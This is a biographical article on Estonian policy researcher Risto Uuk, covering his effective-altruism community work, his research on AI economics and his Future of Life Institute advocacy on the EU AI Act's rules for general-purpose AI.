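# Risto Uuk: his career from Estonia to head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute

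## Education and first work in Estonia

Risto Uuk is an Estonian policy researcher who leads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit working to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all AI. His FLI staff biography, *Risto Uuk*, also lists doctoral research at KU Leuven in Belgium, a seat on the Estonian government's AI advisory board, and a forthcoming co-authored book, *The AI Endgame*. He leads the EU AI Act Newsletter, which has more than 50,000 subscribers by FLI's count. FLI credits him with helping to shape the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

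FLI makes grants, runs educational projects and tries to influence policy. Its two priorities in Europe have been promoting beneficial AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons, according to the description of the audio edition of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Uuk told the interview series The Creative Process that the institute has also worked on biological risks, pandemics and nuclear security.

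The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. Much of the Act regulates AI according to its use. It bans a few practices, puts strict requirements on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. Developers of the most capable of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risk.

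Under Article 3 of the Act, a systemic risk comes from a model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because the model reaches many people or could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to products that other firms build on the model. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

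In finance, "systemic risk" means the danger that linked failures will bring down a whole system. For example, one bank defaults, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and lending stops. The Act does not require such a chain of failures. A model that helped amateurs make a chemical weapon could pose a systemic risk even if every other model and company continued to operate normally.

### Timeline

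Most of what is known about Uuk's career comes from short biographies that he or his employers supplied, which list his positions without years. An earlier biography, the OECD's *Risto Uuk*, mentions research support at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit named for risks of human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The European Angel Summit's *Risto Uuk* adds a stay at Stanford University and three fellowships. Firmer dates come from his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The profile, *Risto Uuk*, lists ten forum posts between March 2018 and January 2022.

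| Post or degree | Date | Is the date documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree, Tallinn University | Unknown | No |
| Effective Altruism Estonia | Running it by March 2018, active until at least May 2019 | Yes, by dated forum posts |
| Master's degree, London School of Economics | Finished after April 2019 | In part: a dated post gives the earliest limit |
| Research support, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Unknown | No |
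| Research for the European Commission on trustworthy AI | Unknown | Not in the biographies |
| World Economic Forum project on AI and the economy | Unknown | Not in the biographies |
| FLI, at first as policy researcher | By January 2022 | Yes, by a dated forum post |
| Visiting researcher, Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Unknown | Not in the biographies |
| Doctoral researcher, KU Leuven | Current | Start not in the biographies |
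| FLI, head of European policy and research | Current | Start not in the biographies |
| Estonian government AI advisory board | Current | Start not in the biographies |

### Education

Uuk holds a bachelor's degree from Tallinn University and a master's in Philosophy and Public Policy from the London School of Economics (LSE). None of the biographies gives a year for either degree or the subject of the bachelor's. His forum post *How to Get the Maximum Value Out of Effective Altruism Conferences* (2019) narrows down the date of the master's, because it lists improving his plan for master's studies at the LSE among his aims for a conference that April.

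Uuk's fellowships are also undated. He held the Global Priorities Fellowship of the Forethought Foundation, a project that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Announcing the new Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research* invited graduate students to apply, especially in economics and philosophy, so he probably held it during his master's or later. He also had a place in the International Strategy Forum, which the non-profit Schmidt Futures ran with the European Council on Foreign Relations, and held the Ronald Coase Fellowship of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

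### Effective Altruism Estonia

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. *What's bad about being good?*, from the University of St Andrews, contrasts this with how people usually choose a charity, which is by emotional connection rather than evidence of what a donation achieves.

The company directory Regia.ee lists the Estonian group, *Mittetulundusühing Efektiivne Altruism Eesti*, as a non-profit registered on 4 August 2017. When Uuk introduced himself on the forum the following March, he wrote "I run EA Estonia" but did not call himself its founder. He later wrote that he had received funding to leave his previous job and plan his studies properly, and that his output had risen by more than 400 per cent as a result. He did not name the funder or the job.

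In March 2018, Uuk posted a draft guide to running reading groups, which EA Estonia had started doing the semester before. He had looked for a thorough guide and found none, so he wrote a draft and asked other groups to improve it. Much of the guide is practical advice, such as having six to ten members, a moderator who prepares questions but does not dominate, and a feedback form. A good part is about philosophy, and advises readers to find an argument's conclusion first, then its premises, and to judge it only once they can summarise it fairly. The guide borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that a critic should restate an opponent's view so well that the opponent thanks him for it.

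It also contains a chapter-by-chapter set of questions on *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. Several concern the book's weak points, such as whether sceptics of foreign aid have any good arguments, whether there is a danger in always trying to do the most good, and whether people should settle for "good enough" instead. The questions do not show how Uuk would have answered them, but the group was evidently meant to argue with the book as well as learn from it.

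Uuk preferred small, demanding formats to large audiences. In an early comment on his forum profile, *Risto Uuk*, he described a public event on AI safety that drew about 80 people. A former organiser had congratulated the group on the turnout, but Uuk wrote that some of its more in-depth projects gave him a greater sense of accomplishment and that study groups seemed far more useful than events. In *How to Make Short EA Videos* (2019), he wrote that the group concentrated on long blog posts, podcasts, intensive reading clubs and research projects that involved hours of conversation each week. Someone had offered to make about ten videos of under 30 seconds each, and Uuk asked the forum how to avoid spreading wrong ideas and whether to make the videos at all.

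Some of the work was very small. *Community Builders, Watch EAG Videos with Your Members* (2018) describes an afternoon when seven people watched recorded conference talks on basic income, the psychology of altruism and the far future of intelligent life, and discussed each one afterward. Uuk thought the event was worth copying because it took so little effort, and he reported that the feedback showed some increase in motivation. One reader objected that people don't remember well how motivated they were a few hours earlier, and that they tend to please whoever asks. That reader gave more weight to the question about specific actions.

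By April 2019 Uuk had attended five conferences, beginning with Oxford in 2016, where he arrived unprepared, knew nobody and tired quickly. He volunteered at the London conference in 2017 and spoke there in 2018. Before a Nordic conference in 2019, he gathered the eight Estonian participants in a pub and had each of them fill in a slide with a photograph, a plan for improving the world, and the help they needed or could offer. He advised people to prioritise meetings over lectures, which they could usually watch later. A commenter with experience of academic conferences partly disagreed, saying that talks hold attention better in person and that the audience can ask questions.

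### The stipend experiment

The project Uuk documented most fully was a paid course of study in the autumn of 2018. He published an account of it that year, but the forum post is dated June 2020 because he resubmitted it after some people could not open the link.

EA Estonia offered adults 350 euros each to spend two months reading, translating and discussing articles about effective altruism. The organisers set the sum at roughly what professional translators in Estonia would earn for the same volume of text. Applicants sent a résumé, a motivation letter and a short trial translation, and the organisers scored motivation and translation from one to three. Ten people applied, all strangers to the group. Five got a place, though stricter selection would have left only three. Uuk wrote that the two doubtful candidates turned out to be quite promising, and that the organisers' intuitions about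 them had been unreliable.

Each week began with a short planning call. Later in the week, participants met for an hour and a half in groups of two or three with an experienced organiser and explained the articles they were translating to each other. Long articles soon caused a backlog, so in the third and seventh weeks the groups discussed a podcast episode instead. Participants very much liked spending a whole session on one episode rather than covering several topics, though they thought a mix would also work well.

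The stipends cost 1,750 euros in total. Two organisers logged 65 hours, or 13 for each participant, and Uuk said the true figure was higher because they had not tracked all their preparation. The group had hoped for eight publishable translations. It got at least 16 translated articles, at about 109 euros each, though it had published only four on its blog when he wrote.

Uuk wanted translations, but his main aim was to attract newcomers who would stay involved. His target was for at least one person to want to continue after the two months, and all five said they did. One was considering a career in AI policy, another was thinking about mental health and animal welfare, and a third planned to take effective altruism into account when choosing a degree. Two had never heard of effective altruism before the offer, which makes it likelier that the stipend prompted their interest. Uuk expected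 two or three participants to take significant steps in their education or careers.

These were statements of intent made to the people who had paid for the course, and they have the weakness the reader had pointed out in the feedback from the video afternoon. Uuk saw part of the problem and warned that some of the enthusiasm was probably exaggerated. He also arranged follow-ups, including a deadline for one participant to finish a written career plan.

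After resubmitting the post, Uuk told readers that he had expected several highly engaged new members, but that the participants were only weakly involved and the project's cost-effectiveness was "not high". He said there might be indirect benefits, such as publicity, but that he did not understand them well. He gave no figures for this later judgment, so it is less precise than his first report, but it is based on what participants did afterwards rather than on their stated intentions. By then he had also outlined a simpler nine-week reading plan, based on MacAskill's book, for another stipend.

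One reason for the experiment was a fear that a small community would stop functioning if a few motivated people left for jobs abroad. Uuk himself went to the LSE and then to Brussels, and the group carried on. Triin Teesalu was the group's co-director when NENO, Estonia's network of non-profits, profiled it in *Our new member* (2024). *Untapping the Philanthropic Potential in Estonia* reports that the group's volunteers have moved $317,758 to charities through a donation platform that opened in December 2021, well after Uuk's posts about running the group.

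### Interests before AI policy

AI was one of several subjects Uuk posted about in these years, and he often returned to the question of how to choose between causes. In March 2019 he shared a podcast interview with Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who argues that governments should rank problems by the return on money spent and thinks climate policy often does badly on that test. Ten days earlier, Uuk had asked the forum what people working on animal welfare disagree about. In June he linked to a report claiming that scientists understate the existential risk from climate change. Lomborg and the report take nearly opposite views on climate change, so the links are better evidence of what Uuk was reading than of what he believed.

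Uuk was preparing a project on existential risks for an organisation that had not worked on them before, and readers had evidently asked why it put climate change first. He answered in an undated comment on his forum page, *Risto Uuk*, that the EU arguably had a larger part to play in climate initiatives than in reducing nuclear risks. His answer was about the EU's influence and left open which danger was greater.

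His early remarks on AI were brief, and he did not always side with those most worried about it. After listening to the podcaster Sam Harris question the psychologist Steven Pinker about AI safety, he wrote that Pinker, a well-known sceptic of AI catastrophe, had seemed more nuanced and evidence-based than Harris. By April 2019 he was looking for collaborators in AI policy, community building and global priorities research, and his conference schedule included a meeting on AI governance. In another early comment he quoted advice recommending AI policy to talented Americans, and asked whether similar work in the European Union could be a high-impact career for everyone else.

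## Research for the European Commission and the World Economic Forum

Uuk then did that kind of work in Europe himself, starting with several short research jobs. FLI's EU team took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2022, and the opening post, *AMA*, lists three of these jobs in his biography. He had researched trustworthy AI for the European Commission, supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and worked on a World Economic Forum project about AI and the economy. All three date from January 2022 or earlier, but their order is unknown. Only the World Economic Forum project has a known publication that credits him.

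### Trustworthy AI

Uuk's biographies mention the Commission work only briefly. The Nexa Center's announcement of his talk, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adds a link to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, made up of 52 independent experts, presented these guidelines to the Commission in April 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

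The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) lists the guidelines' seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and societal well-being; and accountability. These requirements are too broad to give a software team much to act on, so the experts added a checklist of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

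Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) quotes some of the questions in the final version. Developers had to consider whether independent third parties could audit their system, whether they had a process for monitoring it against the list, and whether people it harmed had a means of redress. For example, a bank using AI to screen loan applications would have to work out how a wrongly rejected applicant could get the decision corrected.

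The Commission opened the first version of the checklist for testing on 26 June 2019. More than 300 organisations had already expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019). The test ran until 1 December. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes three ways it collected feedback: registered participants filled in an online survey, members of an online forum called the European AI Alliance shared good practices, and selected organisations gave in-depth interviews. More than 350 stakeholders took part. The experts used the feedback to revise the list and published the final version in July 2020 with a web tool.

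This tested whether organisations could use the checklist and where it needed adapting to particular kinds of AI. It could not show whether the checklist made systems safer, since the participants were volunteers reporting on their own experience. The experts wrote that nothing in the guidelines created legal rights or obligations, and they left others to determine what existing law required. Companies could ignore the checklist without penalty, though the AI Act later imposed binding duties.

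Uuk's role is undocumented. Neither of the Commission's accounts of the checklist mentions him, and his biographies do not list him as one of the 52 experts. He could have contributed to the guidelines, to the interviews with organisations or to a later study that built on the guidelines, and the link in the talk announcement is consistent with all three.

### Research support and a graduate fellowship

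Uuk provided research support on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, according to the OECD's biography of him from his time as a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute. The initiative provides operational support to other people's research and says it has helped more than 105 groups and projects, including university laboratories, fellowship programmes and policy initiatives. Uuk may have done research for the initiative itself or helped one of these groups. No biography names a supervisor or a finished paper from this work, and the Future of Life Institute omits the post from its current biography of him.

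The Forethought Foundation advertised the first round of the Global Priorities Fellowship on PhilJobs. The grant offered full-time master's and doctoral students £5,000 a year, productivity coaching and a yearly event in Oxford. Applications closed in December 2018, and payments were due to begin the following September. Fellows could apply to extend the grant until they finished their degrees, and only they could apply for full doctoral funding.

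Global priorities research uses economics and philosophy to study how people and institutions should spend limited resources to improve the world as much as possible, taking the long-term future into account. The advertisement's sample questions included how bad human extinction would be and whether to maximise expected value (the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability) even when the probability is tiny. Under that rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives is worth as much as saving a thousand people for certain. Some philosophers accept this, while others reject the rule because of it.

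The fellowship suited Uuk, who had spent several years discussing how to choose between causes. It also had a connection to his reading group in Estonia, whose questions covered a book by William MacAskill. MacAskill founded the Forethought Foundation in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. The foundation closed in 2024.

The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists only the 2019 fellows who returned for 2020, and Uuk is not among them. He may have held the grant for one year or joined a later group. His biographies do not give a research topic for the grant.

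### Positive AI Economic Futures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the World Economic Forum project in April 2020 with Charles-Edouard Bouée, a senior adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger. Both belonged to the Forum's Global AI Council, a group of leaders from government, business, universities and civil society.

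That October, Russell and Bouée (2020) assumed in *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* that AI would eventually be able to do the great majority of what people now call work, including all routine physical and mental labour. They were concerned about more than lost income. Even optimistic economists, they wrote, expected a world with a high standard of living in which few people had a useful role, so that life might feel like a cruise on which everyone was a passenger. They thought people had written much more about painful transitions than about what a good outcome would be.

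They therefore brought in science-fiction writers as well as economists, policymakers and AI researchers. The XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, organised a parallel contest for short films about the future economy. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and interviews, according to *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021). They included the novelists Ken Liu and Madeline Ashby and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons. The group met online. Interviews with 14 leading economists followed the workshops, according to a notice from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government about another contributor, Caroline Jeanmaire. The report appeared on 22 November 2021.

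The report was about what a good economy would look like if machines outdid people at every task. The technical term for this is "high-level machine intelligence". Catenacci's (2022) summary of the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Positive AI Economic Futures*, defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

That is a stronger assumption than the one Russell and Bouée started with. People can move into whatever work is left if AI can do most of it, but if AI can do every task better and at lower cost, employers have no financial reason to hire a person for anything, including jobs that do not exist yet. Paid work would then survive only where customers preferred a human or society chose to limit automation.

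The report took its timescale from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018. The median estimate among the computer scientists who responded was a 50 per cent chance of such machines within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. Russell and Susskind pointed out that some respondents expected the technology much sooner and others much later, if at all. They argued that even the possibility deserved attention.

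This was the view before ChatGPT's release. An audio edition of the report by Russell and Susskind now includes a note that the release seems to have shifted expert predictions. Forecasts have generally moved earlier since then.

### The six visions

Participants disagreed about whether people would still need jobs. One side thought that freedom from work would let people explore, volunteer and improve themselves, and usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other side regarded a basic income as an admission of failure, because it assumed that most people would have nothing of economic value to offer. This side expected people to earn a living from services that customers want from a human, such as therapy, tutoring and life coaching.

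Both sides thought education would have to change. Schools do little to prepare people for a life without economic constraints, and Russell and Susskind wrote that education and research were also weak on the skills personal services would require.

The report set out six possible futures rather than choosing between these positions. Russell and Susskind outline the six futures along with suggested policies, and Catenacci gives the main obstacle to each.

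| Vision | What it would look like | Main obstacle | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | AI makes the world economy ten times larger, and people everywhere share the gains | Human skills lose value and a few billionaires own the important assets | Redistribution, a global tax regime and better unemployment insurance |
| Realigned companies | Large companies develop AI that benefits humanity, without excessive power | Digital markets concentrate wealth and political power in a few firms | New ownership structures and updated competition law |
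| Flexible labour markets | People move into newly created occupations | Those most likely to lose their jobs are often the least able to take new ones | Serious retraining later in life, with a safety net during it |
| Human-centric AI | Society chooses technologies that increase the demand for workers | The tax system favours automation | Rewards for technology that complements workers, and taxes on automation where necessary |
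| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do dangerous and boring work, and people do safer and more satisfying work | AI could make jobs worse through surveillance and aggressive targets | Protection of working conditions, stronger unions and more workers on company boards |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | Unpaid activities replace jobs as a source of purpose | Many people find meaning in work, and access to meaningful activities could be unequal | A basic income, possibly with conditions such as education |

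A country could pursue some of the visions together by redistributing income, breaking up powerful companies and protecting working conditions, but others conflict. Taxing automation to preserve jobs would slow the growth in output that is supposed to pay for shared prosperity, and it would delay the life without work that the last vision presents as good.

The visions also differ in how well they suit a world with high-level machine intelligence, which the report assumes. Retraining helps a worker who has lost one job move into another, but not if machines can do that job better and more cheaply too. Flexible labour markets are therefore a more convincing plan for the years before high-level machine intelligence than for those after it. Redistribution and a basic income could work even if no one's labour had a market value, provided governments could tax whoever owned the machines. Russell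 and Susskind acknowledged that none of the six futures was clearly achievable or desirable, and that some of them conflicted with each other.

Later evidence partly supports the worry about how the gains would be shared. A survey in the World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) found that more than half of business executives expected AI to displace existing jobs, while 24 per cent expected it to create new ones. Nearly 45 per cent expected higher profit margins, and far fewer expected higher wages. These expectations are a better guide to companies' plans than to what will happen. The Forum's new employment scenarios extend only to 2030.

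The project was mainly about the economics of automation. Most of its proposals concerned taxes, welfare, education, competition and labour law, and few would have required AI developers to test a model or report a danger. Uuk's later work at FLI dealt much more with such requirements. He returned to economics in a 2025 lecture on labour and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

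### Uuk's part in the report

Catenacci names seven contributors: Hendrik Abel, Sebastian Haag, Caroline Jeanmaire, Stuart Russell, Conor Sanchez, Daniel Susskind and Uuk. The list is alphabetical, so Uuk's place at the end does not indicate how much he did. Russell and Susskind, an economist at Oxford, led the report. The Blavatnik School records that Jeanmaire contributed to the workshops, but there is no similar account of whether Uuk organised sessions, interviewed economists or drafted text.

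The World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021) formally lists UC Berkeley as its author. Russell's centre at Berkeley and Roland Berger were the Forum's partners in the publication, so people who worked on it were not necessarily Forum employees.

Uuk's biographies vary in how precisely they describe his work for the World Economic Forum. The Future of Life Institute's current version says he worked "at" the Forum, which suggests a staff job. The Creative Process introduced him as the institute's head of EU policy and said he had "worked with" the Forum, the European Commission and thinkers such as Stuart Russell and Daniel Susskind. His contributor biography at Tech Policy Press, also from his time in that post, is the most precise, stating that he worked for the Forum on one project "together with Stuart Russell, Daniel Susskind and others".

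That description matches the list of contributors. "Worked for the World Economic Forum" probably refers to his work on this one report, sometime between the project's launch in April 2020 and the report's publication in November 2021. It is not known who employed or paid him during that time.

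## From policy researcher to head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute

FLI began its EU work in 2021 by hiring Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who had served in Iraq, led the advocacy in Brussels and national capitals as director of European policy. Uuk was the policy researcher. They started work in Brussels in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, according to *AMA*, a forum thread where they took questions in January 2022.

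### Why Brussels

The two men described their work on AI as reducing its "(existential) risk", and for this they dealt mainly with the EU institutions. They chose to work on the AI Act because it was the first AI law from a major regulator and could influence how other countries handled more powerful systems. On autonomous weapons, FLI's other priority in Europe, they dealt with national governments, since the EU has little say over security. They hoped this work would also teach them about global coordination.

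Uuk thought the biggest bottleneck was that very few people worked on these issues. He also thought there was too little policy research that was both long-term and practical enough to use. When asked when AI would reach superintelligence, he deferred to others and cited a survey whose median estimate for human-level AI was about 35 years.

A reader asked whether it mattered that the EU was not an AI superpower. Uuk called this an important argument but thought the EU could play a major role anyway. One reason was the "Brussels effect", by which companies and foreign governments adopt EU rules because the European market is so large. Another was Europe's place in the semiconductor supply chain. He also thought that he was far better placed to work on EU policy than on American or Chinese policy, and that so few people did it that the work mattered even if other regions mattered more. This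 answered his own earlier question to the forum about whether EU policy could be a high-impact career. The argument that few people work on EU policy has weakened since, as nearly a thousand stakeholders later helped draft a single code under the Act.

The team was less open about tactics. One reader cited research suggesting that proposals from the Commission department behind the AI Act had a 40 to 55 per cent chance of becoming law unchanged. He asked what FLI's estimate was and which EU institution had been most receptive. Uuk named some of the countries FLI had approached, including Sweden, Estonia and France, and the team sent further answers privately.

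### Promotion

Uuk was still a policy researcher on 13 February 2023, the date of episode 139 of the podcast *AI and You*. By November 2024, an online staff listing for the Future of Life Institute gave his title as Head of EU Policy and Research, above an older biography that still called him a policy researcher. He was therefore promoted between those dates.

The change from "EU" to "European" came later. Uuk still used the older title on his social media profile in late November 2025, when he was hiring someone to work on enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules. His biography at the Future of Life Institute had the new title by 25 May 2026. The change may reflect a wider remit or only new wording.

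### The website and newsletter

Uuk's most visible products at FLI are a website about the AI Act and a newsletter. The website carries a page by Uuk, *The AI Act*, dated 27 August 2021. In a forum comment, Uuk wrote that he and his colleagues wanted to serve both the general public and people following the law closely. At first they offered the draft text, its annexes, some analyses and the latest news. The site now also has a compliance checker, guides for small businesses and recruiters, and pages in French, German and Spanish. An earlier biography of Uuk at Tech Policy Press describes the site as one of the top results in a search for the Act.

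The EU AI Act Newsletter comes out every two weeks. Issue 67 appeared on 16 December 2024, and Uuk published issue 92 on 15 December 2025. At that pace, the first issue would have appeared around spring 2022. The number of subscribers grew from more than 45,000, according to the Tech Policy Press biography, to more than 50,000 by May 2026.

A typical issue summarises other people's reporting and analysis, and some issues also list jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from 2026, leads with a POLITICO report that negotiators had failed to agree on delaying parts of the Act, mainly because of a dispute over machinery and medical devices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* includes demands for stricter rules on AI in migration and a small-business association's case for an EU AI Office.

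FLI lobbies on the same law, so it has an interest in how people understand the law. A reliable news service makes FLI useful to officials, journalists and companies who might ignore a position paper, and it saves small campaign groups the work of following negotiations. It could also ease the staff shortage Uuk described in 2022 by attracting people to the field and showing them vacancies.

An editor can summarise every item fairly and still favour one side by choosing which items to include. FLI puts its name on the newsletter, and the description of the audio edition gives FLI's number in the EU's lobbying register. Uuk has also included criticism of ideas close to FLI's own. For example, issue 67 summarised an analysis arguing that a draft list of systemic risks concentrated on remote hazards and overlooked more immediate ones. This is only one example, and nobody appears to have checked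 every issue for bias.

### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

According to FLI's biography of him, Uuk "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The law's history supports this claim better for general-purpose AI than for systemic risk.

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI only by its use, which worked poorly for a model that could be used in thousands of products. If a small European firm built a recruitment tool on a large American model, the firm would have to meet the requirements, even though only the model's developer knew how it had been trained.

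FLI published its first response, the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), on 4 August that year. A literature note on the paper, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, lists three main recommendations: account for the full and future risks of AI, strengthen fundamental rights, and boost innovation. FLI's evidence included the language model GPT-3, which often linked Muslims to violence. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) wrote that FLI and others had warned in that consultation that the proposal had no answer to general-purpose AI. He was crediting his own employer with foresight five years later, but the paper's date confirms that FLI had joined the debate more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

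The Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first change. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a separate article on general-purpose systems in November 2021. France took over the presidency in January 2022 and developed the idea.

Uuk's own part is easiest to see that spring. In March, FLI listed Brakel's address as the contact for its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), but in May it listed only Uuk for *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The May paper proposed legal text, starting with a definition of general-purpose AI based on the number of things a system can do. A system that finds signs of skin cancer in photographs or one that finds potholes has a single purpose, while a general-purpose system has many, including some its developer never intended.

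Under FLI's draft articles, developers would have had to assess foreseeable misuse, pass safety information to customers, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An independent body would also have had to assess each system before it went on sale. FLI argued that one flaw could spread to hundreds of applications and that developers were best placed to find it, but accepted that no developer could foresee every use. The paper did not mention human extinction, although the team had told the forum four months earlier that existential risk was a priority. Its arguments were about bias, leaked personal data and the burden on small companies, which were probably more persuasive to EU lawmakers.

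In June, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the Council's new article still failed to address the harms from these systems. Kris Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, so the case for regulation already had support beyond groups worried about extreme risks. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reported that FLI published a letter in October in which ten civil society organisations, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, asked for developers to have duties to meet before releasing their systems.

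The Council agreed in late 2022 that some requirements for high-risk AI should also apply to general-purpose systems. It left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Parliament went further in June 2023 with separate duties for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

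A month later, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out what FLI wanted from the final negotiations. Brakel and Uuk asked lawmakers to put the rules in the Act instead of leaving them to the Commission. They also wanted developers to check who their customers were and what they did with a model, much as banks check theirs. Against the claim that regulation would hold Europe back, they cited aviation, where fatality risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. Those figures show that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but not that regulation caused the growth.

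Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The table compares it with FLI's main requests from 2022 and 2023.

| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Rules on general-purpose AI in the law itself | Yes, though a voluntary code supplies much of the detail |
| Safety information for companies that build on a model | Technical information for those companies, with an exemption for most open-source models |
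| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Evaluation and adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk |
| Assessment by an independent body before release | No such general duty |
| Checks on customers and their use of a model | No such duty |
| The same duties for all general-purpose systems | Stricter duties for the most capable models |
| A new EU agency called the AI Office | An AI Office inside the Commission |

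Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave to find out what needs safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), the Commission can also add a model to the systemic-risk group on the advice of its scientific experts, even if the model was trained with less computing power than the threshold.

### Who deserves the credit

The Act covers general-purpose AI, which was FLI's main request. The systemic-risk rules are harder to trace to FLI. Brakel and Uuk asked for assessments to consider "systemic risks to society as a whole", and the final definition has similar wording, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already used the term. The five recommendations at the front of their paper included neither a computing threshold nor a stricter tier for the most capable models. The pair wanted outside assessment for every general-purpose system, so the tier looks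 more like a compromise than their proposal.

Many others pressed for the same broad result. In April 2023, researchers including Amba Kak and Timnit Gebru argued in an AI Now Institute brief, with more than 50 signatories, that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. Much of the argument about small businesses in FLI's May 2022 paper came from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation. The paper also noted that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had suggested a version of its definition, but did not establish who had the idea first. Uuk himself gives much of the credit to the Slovenian and French presidencies and to ChatGPT, which he thinks made the gap politically impossible to ignore.

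Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes a "fierce" campaign by large technology firms against covering general-purpose AI in the Act. Later that year, 150 European companies signed a letter saying the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, and Social Europe reported that French, German and Italian officials met the industry in October. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, then called for "innovation-friendly" rules. This opposition makes it more likely that the groups demanding regulation had some effect, since the provisions could have disappeared without them, but it doesn't show how much of that effect was due to FLI rather than its allies.

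The evidence of Uuk's own role is the May 2022 paper with his address on it, the article with Shrishak and the July 2023 paper he wrote with Brakel. These show that he helped make FLI's case at two important stages. It is fair to say he "contributed", but the documents do not connect him to a particular clause.

Some critics object to the worries behind FLI's work. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the tobacco firms that spread doubt about the dangers of smoking, and argued that AI companies instead distract the public with potential future risks. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes a milder line in its *Position Paper*, which accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to giving AGI outsized attention when existing models already need governing.

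The charge of distraction doesn't fit FLI's work on the Act well, because FLI asked for binding duties on the largest developers and argued largely from harms that had already occurred. AlgorithmWatch's concern applies more strongly to the systemic-risk rules, because the strictest duties cover only a few very capable models, and a less capable model can still discriminate against job applicants.

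### Manipulation

Uuk also worked on the Act's ban on manipulative AI. In an early 2022 article for EURACTIV, a news outlet covering EU policy, he and his co-author asked lawmakers to widen the definition of manipulation and to count harm to society as well as physical and psychological harm to individuals. An automated campaign that slightly nudges a million voters, for example, could change the result of an election without injuring any single voter.

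It is difficult to decide how broad a ban should be. A reader of the forum thread welcomed the idea and proposed treating many advertising techniques as manipulation, including appeals to shame and misleading graphs. A ban that broad would cover much of ordinary marketing, and harm to society is difficult to trace to one system. The reader also suggested teaching people to recognise manipulative advertising, which would avoid the problem of definition but leave people to protect themselves. The adopted Act is somewhat closer to Uuk's position, as it bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm to a person or group.

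### The argument over delay

By 2025 the dispute had moved from the content of the rules to when they should apply. The duties for developers of general-purpose AI were due to take effect on 2 August. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting them, was expected by May but had not appeared. On 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist "in workable form". Three days later, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause.

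Caroli and Uuk (2025) replied in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* on 10 July, hours before the Commission published the Code. Laura Caroli was a former senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She and Uuk pointed out that the duties came from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024, and that the Code was only an optional way to meet them. They argued that the strictest rules would affect a handful of companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks, and that a delay would punish companies that had prepared in good faith.

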